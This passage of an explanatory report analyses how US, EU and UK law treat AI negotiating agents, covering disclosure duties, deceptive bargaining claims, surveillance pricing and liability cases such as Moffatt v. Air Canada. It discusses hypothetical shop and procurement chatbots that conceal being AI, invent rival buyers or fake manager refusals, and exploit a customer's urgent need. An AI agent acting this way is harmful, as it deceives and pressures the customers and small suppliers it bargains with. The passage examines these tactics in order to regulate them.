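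The Maine law took effect in September 2025. According to CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, a breach is an unfair trade practice, which the state attorney general can pursue, and penalties run up to $1,000. Whether that deters a company depends on how the state counts violations. Suppose a bot makes 16 more sales per 100 conversations when it doesn't disclose that it is a bot, and each sale earns $100 in profit. The company gains $1,600, which is more than a single $1,000 penalty but far less than the $100,000 it would owe if the state penalized each conversation at that rate.

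### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU has the broadest of these rules. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already in use by then. Late disclosure, which softened customers' reactions in the 2019 experiment, is therefore illegal in the EU.

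There are two exceptions. A provider needn't disclose what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the law exempts some AI systems used to investigate crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly, as leaving almost no doubt. They give the example of a coding assistant available only to professional developers. A chatbot on a public shopping website wouldn't normally qualify, because children and people who know little about AI may use it too.

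Under the guidelines, one prominent notice at the start is usually enough, although riskier settings such as financial advice or complaints may need reminders. The system must also identify itself as an AI when someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant".

The rule covers business suppliers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a list of questions and answers, confirms that the rule protects consumers, professionals and other users. The guidelines mention AI agents that negotiate or conclude contracts, including when the person on the other side represents a company.

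Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose whom it acts for. Article 50 itself mentions only disclosing that the system is an AI, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a court might not enforce this addition. A footnote describes digital wallets as one optional way for agents to identify themselves. The wallets could store verified statements of what an agent has authority to do. Before agreeing to anything in return, a supplier could then check that a buyer's chatbot has authority to promise 60 days' notice.

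The duty falls on the system's provider rather than on a business that only uses it, as Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out. If a mattress shop uses Nibble's product, Nibble would normally be the provider. But a shop that builds its own chatbot, or has one built and runs it under its own name, is the provider.

Companies that make bargaining agents for consumers must also ensure that the agents disclose that they are AIs. If DoNotPay released a bot in the EU that haggled over internet bills, Article 50 of the EU AI Act would require the company to make the bot tell call-centre workers that it was an AI. DoNotPay's bot didn't do this with Comcast, where it wrote under its user's name. The duty belongs to the provider, so the user wouldn't be responsible for the disclosure.

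Article 50 is about informing people, so it doesn't require agents that deal only with other agents, as in Project Deal's haggling, to disclose anything to each other. For the same reason, it doesn't settle the dispute over whether agents such as Comet must identify themselves to Amazon's website.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million, and a small company with a turnover of €5 million could pay up to €150,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

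### One shop chatbot and one procurement chatbot

Suppose a mattress shop with annual revenue of $80 million has a chatbot that haggles as "Sam, your shopping assistant", and a retailer with annual revenue of $5 billion has one that emails small suppliers as "Alex from purchasing". A language model writes both chatbots' messages, and neither chatbot discloses that it is an AI. The table shows whether each company would be breaking each law if the person bargaining with its chatbot were in the place that law covers.

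| Law | Sam, haggling with a customer | Alex, bargaining with the owner of a cart maker |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2019 law | Only if the shop also means to deceive customers about the content | Only if the retailer also means to deceive the owner about the content |
| California's AB 1609, from 2027 | No, because the shop is too small | Probably not, because the owner isn't a customer |
| Utah | Only if a customer clearly asks and Sam doesn't disclose it | Probably not, because this isn't a consumer transaction |
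| Maine | Yes, if a reasonable consumer could take Sam for a person | Probably not, because the owner isn't a consumer |
| EU | Yes | Yes |

The shop could comply with all five by having Sam open with "I'm an AI negotiating for the shop" and keeping that notice on the screen. Customers would then see both that Sam is an AI and that it works for the shop.

Alex can do more without identifying itself, at least in the United States. The cart maker's owner may have far more at stake than someone buying a mattress, but three of the four state laws probably don't protect the owner. Even in the EU, the retailer could avoid the duty to disclose by having its staff properly review Alex's messages and send them as their own. The owner would then be writing to a person, but a program could still be working out the lowest offer the owner would accept.

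None of these laws requires a company to disclose that its agent is looking for the least a person will accept. Even if one did, the owner might not benefit much, because a cart maker that depends on the retailer could receive all five disclosures and still have to take a poor offer.

### When a disclosure helps the agent

A true statement about whom an agent acts for may also make people accept worse offers. In the Osaka experiment, people accepted an AI's low offers more often when another person might receive its earnings. If the seller of a guitar is a student, her agent could truthfully tell the buyer, "I'm an AI acting for the seller," or "I'm an AI helping a student sell her guitar." If the second makes the buyer feel that haggling would take money from a student, they may pay 265 yuan instead of 250.

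A company could test several versions of the disclosure on its customers and keep whichever one gets the best prices. The disclosure would then be another sales technique, like the appeals to identity on FishBargain's list. In the Osaka study, the person who might benefit was another participant, so naming a large company might not have the same effect.

A regulator could prevent most of this by requiring set wording for the disclosure, such as "I am an AI negotiating for" followed by the principal's name. The agent could still answer questions about the seller, but it couldn't open with a story chosen to make the buyer pay more.

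## False claims and pressure in bargaining: what the law forbids

An agent can identify itself in the required words and still lie about the price, the item or a rival buyer. Older laws on deception cover many of those lies. They generally let negotiators bluff about their own limits but not lie about facts, and an agent's statements are sometimes hard to classify as one or the other.

### What a human negotiator may say

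The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. A fact is material if it matters to the other side's decision. Under the official comment on the rule, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of fact. A lawyer selling a bike for a client could therefore say that the client wants at least $80, even if the client would take $40.

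Inventing a figure, however, breaks the rule. The Law for Lawyers Today's *must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives the example of a lawyer who overstates a cost that will really be only $20 per employee. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* draws the line at a "specific, verifiable false claim", such as saying that evidence exists when it doesn't. The text published by Washington Courts also counts some partly true but misleading statements as misrepresentations.

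Bluffs about limits get more tolerance partly because experienced negotiators expect them. A person's limit is also hard to determine because it can change. A seller who would take $40 for a bike in the morning may want $60 after a friend admires it.

The rule binds only lawyers, but contract law treats other negotiators similarly. Someone who agreed to a deal because of a false statement of fact can often cancel it and sometimes claim damages. They usually have no claim over puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "the best bike in town".

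### Is bargaining like poker?

The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's 1968 article in Harvard Business Review. Carr compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes him as writing that the "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion." He also thought that people who refuse to bluff put themselves at a serious disadvantage, according to the outline in *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*.

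The defence depends on both sides knowing the rules, as Theology of Work points out. Two purchasing managers probably know them, but a customer who has never haggled with a shop's chatbot may not. Shen and Jin found that people tend to think of algorithms as precise and well informed, so if the chatbot writes that $80 is its lowest price, the customer may take this as a report of how the software works.

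The usual excuse for bluffing about a price limit is that the limit is only an intention, which may change. That excuse is weaker for an AI agent than for a person, because a shop's chatbot usually has a minimum price in its settings. If the minimum is $40 and the chatbot says it cannot go below $80, its claim is false, and anyone who can see the settings can check it.

Carr's poker comparison also gives little support to an agent that works out people's limits from personal data. Poker players may study an opponent's bets and face, but they may not look at the opponent's cards. Learning from a customer's bids is like studying an opponent's bets, but buying a file on the customer's income is closer to looking at the cards.

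### The main laws on unfair selling

In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The lawyers' rule, by contrast, requires actual knowledge, which would be awkward to apply to an agent that made up a rival buyer because it had no information about other buyers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but the states have similar laws, and many of them let customers sue.

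The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from misleading consumers or pressuring them aggressively. It also blacklists practices that are always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they affected anyone. One is trying to rush a consumer's decision by falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar rules, including a ban on false time limits. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

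Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, adds two bans aimed at AI systems. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Talking someone with heavy debts into a repayment plan that left them unable to pay rent might meet that threshold, but getting a buyer to overpay by $15 for a bike normally wouldn't.

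### Five sentences from a bike shop's agent

Suppose a bike shop's agent is selling a used bike listed at $100. The shop lets the agent go as low as $40. Nobody else has asked about the bike, no manager is involved, and the shop has repaired several cracked frames on the same model. The customer has mentioned that their own bike was stolen and they start a job across town tomorrow.

| What the agent writes | Is it true? | Likely position under consumer law |
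|---|---|---|
| "$80. This is my lowest price." | No | Uncertain |
| "Another buyer is coming at six." | No | Illegal |
| "My manager refuses." | No | Probably illegal if it affects what the customer pays |
| "This model never breaks." | No | Probably illegal, because of the repairs |
| "You seem to need this today." | Yes | Probably legal here |

None of the consumer laws above explicitly exempts bluffing about a price limit. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable customer would believe the first sentence and stop haggling because of it. The shop could argue that everyone who haggles knows what "my lowest price" means, and the EU directive does allow exaggerated statements that aren't meant literally. But that argument is weaker when the figure is as exact as $80 and the shop has chosen to have a machine deal with the customer. It would be even weaker if the agent wrote "The system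 won't let me go below $80", which is plainly a claim about the software. An agent can avoid the problem by writing "I can offer you $80", which doesn't reveal the $40.

The invented buyer is the easiest claim to challenge because it is a specific false statement of fact that gives the customer a reason to decide before six. In the EU and the UK, it probably falls under the blacklisted practice of falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time. The vaguer "Someone else may buy it" is harder to challenge. But the FTC looks at the overall impression, so the phrase could still be deceptive if the agent used it to suggest that somebody was already interested.

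A private seller whose agent made the same claim would fall outside the EU directive, which covers only businesses. The buyer might still be able to cancel the deal for misrepresentation. A regulator might also act against the company that supplied the agent, especially if the agent's menu of techniques included creating urgency, as FishBargain's does.

Car salespeople have long blamed an absent manager for refusing a discount. The claim can make a customer stop haggling by suggesting that someone with more authority has rejected the offer. It would matter less if an AI agent made the claim but then agreed to the customer's price anyway. The claim might be literally true if the agent's manager were another AI, as Claudius's was in Anthropic's shop. But a customer told "my manager refuses" would still think that a person had decided.

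Buyers might reasonably take "this model never breaks" as a claim that the bike is unusually reliable, though few would take it literally. The shop's repair records contradict that claim. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. An agent that praises a bike without access to the repair records has no such basis, even if the bike turns out to be reliable. It would be safer for the agent to say "you'll love riding it."

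The last sentence is true, so the rules against deception don't help the customer. If the agent would otherwise have accepted $70 but now insists on $95, the complaint is that it exploited the customer's need. Under Section 5, $25 is a small injury, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people, and 10,000 customers who each overpaid by $25 would have lost $250,000 in total. The shop would answer that the customer could have avoided the loss by going elsewhere, which is a good answer only if another shop is open.

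EU law treats a practice as aggressive if it significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision. One factor is whether the business knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A death in the family could qualify, but needing a bike for work probably wouldn't. UK law may be somewhat more helpful to the person who needs the bike, because it recognises that circumstances can make a person vulnerable.

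Two other practices on the EU blacklist could easily come up in haggling. A seller may not give consumers materially inaccurate information about market conditions to get them to buy on worse than normal market terms. FishBargain's "Compare the Market" skill could lead an agent to do that if it didn't know what similar goods cost. A seller also may not explicitly tell consumers that the seller's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. This ban applies even if the claim is true, so an agent couldn't make it on behalf of a shop that really was struggling.

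### When the agent says nothing and changes the price

The bike shop's agent could use what it knows about the stolen bike without mentioning it, by stopping at $95. Only a law on personalised pricing would be likely to cover this, because nothing in the chat would be false or threatening. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York's city council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

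Since November 2025, New York State has generally required businesses that set a price using an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Violations can cost up to $1,000 each. Customers can't learn from the notice which data the business used or whether the price went up or down. It is unclear whether the law covers an agent that uses only what the customer types while haggling.

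In June, the state legislature voted for a stronger law that would ban what critics call surveillance pricing (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-November, and Lewis (2026), in *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*, expected a decision by the end of the year. Smalley reports that the bill's supporters worry the governor could sign it but have it weakened.

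New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle also have bans, according to Smalley. New York City's ban exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", such as loyalty programmes and student discounts. A shop could argue that every price its chatbot agrees to is a discount from the list price. That argument looks weak if the chatbot used the customer's browsing history to work out the smallest discount they would accept, since nobody outside the shop can see how it chose the amount.

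California doesn't seem to have banned surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* reported a late attempt to restrict the practice. The two-year legislative session has since ended, according to Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026), so supporters would have to start again with a new bill. Smalley's November list of states with bans doesn't include California.

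These bans may also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law that stopped landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, so the state had to show a reasonable fit between the law and its goals. The judge called the decision a "close call". Devlin thinks laws that restrict pricing recommendations are the most vulnerable to free-speech challenges, which would probably include New York's pending ban. Courts usually give governments more freedom to require factual notices, and in October 2025 another federal judge dismissed a challenge by a retailers' group to New York's disclosure law.

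### The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act

Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when they use automated means to personalise a price. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would go further. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

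Article 13 would ban personalised pricing based on profiling if the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm and the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The business wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. If an agent learned that people who write at night accept higher prices, but never classified any of them as vulnerable, its owner might escape the ban. The ban also wouldn't cover most of the people in the earlier example who would accept $10 or $20 of a $100 surplus, unless they were minors or met the legal test of vulnerability.

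The proposal would also change that test by recognising that a person can be vulnerable because of their circumstances. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the proposal's useful clarifications. But the circumstances must be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, points out that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to sales pressure. Many tired or worried customers would probably not count as vulnerable under the proposed test.

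The act would also blacklist ten deceptive design practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The second could affect haggling, because an agent that sends six more offers after a customer has said no might be breaking the law, although making one more offer is normal bargaining.

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, but says deceptive designs have spread anyway because regulators must prove unfairness through complicated assessments. Regulators can act more easily against an invented rival buyer, because the blacklist already covers false time limits.

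Article 26 covers agents that make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that consumers would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose earlier.

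A marketplace that supplied agents to both the buyer and the seller might have such a conflict. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when the buyer's agent agrees to a higher price. Under Article 26, the buyer would find out about the conflict before paying, but the buyer's agent wouldn't have to get a better price.

### What protects a small supplier

Most of these rules protect only consumers. The Digital Fairness Act would cover only dealings between businesses and consumers, as Sibony and colleagues note. The directive it would replace has the same limit. A few countries go further, such as Italy, which extends its rules on unfair practices to very small businesses. In the United States, the FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers, as it did when it objected to DoNotPay's claims about checking small businesses' websites. It is less clear how far this approach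 would help a cart maker that sells to Walmart rather than buying from it.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a cart maker that a rival has offered the same carts for 5% less. If the rival doesn't exist, the cart maker may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages, since misrepresentation law protects businesses too. But it would first have to find out that the rival was invented, and only the retailer knows which bids it has received. The cart maker might also hesitate to sue a customer that buys 40% of its output.

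If the chatbot tells no lies, the cart maker has fewer options. Courts can set aside contracts made under duress, but the threat usually has to be improper, and a retailer is generally free to buy its carts elsewhere. Article 5 of the AI Act isn't limited to consumers, so it could protect the cart maker's owner, but the owner would have to show significant harm and either serious manipulation or exploitation of a listed kind of vulnerability. Dependence on one large customer might count as an economic situation, but that is untested.

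The EU's 2019 directive on unfair trading practices protects some food suppliers against much larger buyers. It forbids these buyers to pay for perishable goods more than 30 days after delivery or to cancel orders for them at short notice. Lawmakers could apply similar limits to other goods. A fixed payment deadline would protect suppliers without requiring anyone to measure the surplus or decide whether a chatbot had been manipulative.

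None of these places generally requires an even split. Courts normally enforce a contract even if one side got nearly all of the gain. The exceptions compare the price with what other people pay. Germany's civil code voids a contract if someone exploits another person's predicament or inexperience to get a clearly disproportionate advantage, and German courts often treat a price of about twice the market value as a sign of such an advantage. California generally bans raising the price of essential goods by more than 10% during an emergency. Both laws would fit the merchant's £5,000 anchor better than the bike sale, because $95 may be close to the going rate for the bike.

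### Who is liable for what an agent writes?

In general, a company is responsible for what its agent tells customers. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's message linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

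Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot wrote. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

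The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was answering a question rather than bargaining. But its reasoning would apply easily to a bike shop whose agent told a customer that a cracked frame had no cracks. The shop couldn't avoid liability by blaming the model or by putting the truth on a page the customer never opened. The company that supplied the agent might be liable too, particularly if it designed the agent to create false urgency.

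Damages are harder to work out when the price was negotiated. Moffatt's loss was roughly the difference between two fares. If a made-up rival buyer persuades someone to pay $80 for a bike, the loss depends on the price they would have agreed without the lie. That price might have been $65, or the shop might have refused to go below $80. Few customers could afford to dispute this for the sake of $15.

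A business that is responsible for its agent doesn't have to honour every price the agent is tricked into offering. In December 2023 a customer got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the dealer didn't honour the deal. Courts generally won't enforce a bargain if the buyer knew the price was a mistake. A customer who haggles a bike down to $40 in good faith is in a much stronger position, even if the shop had meant to set the minimum at $60.

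Consumers can also be responsible for their agents. Laws on unfair selling don't apply to customers, but fraud law does. If DoNotPay's bot had won a refund by inventing outages, Comcast could have tried to recover the money from the customer, who might then have had a claim against DoNotPay.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have punished a company for what an AI agent said while negotiating. The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about the company's advertising. Smalley reports that in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target and Uber, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more or pay some workers less. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

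Officials have occasionally used existing laws to challenge unequal prices. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by several California district attorneys, who accused it of showing customers lower prices on their phones in the parking lot than inside the store. Anyone with a phone could check this by walking into the store. But a customer who haggles with a chatbot sees only one conversation and can't tell whether a rival buyer the chatbot mentions is real.

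An investigator could check whether the agent was inventing other buyers, even without access to the shop's records. Ten testers could ask about the same bike on ten different days, each bidding $60. If the agent told all ten that another buyer was coming that evening, and the bike was still for sale on the tenth day, the investigator would have reason to suspect that the claims were false.
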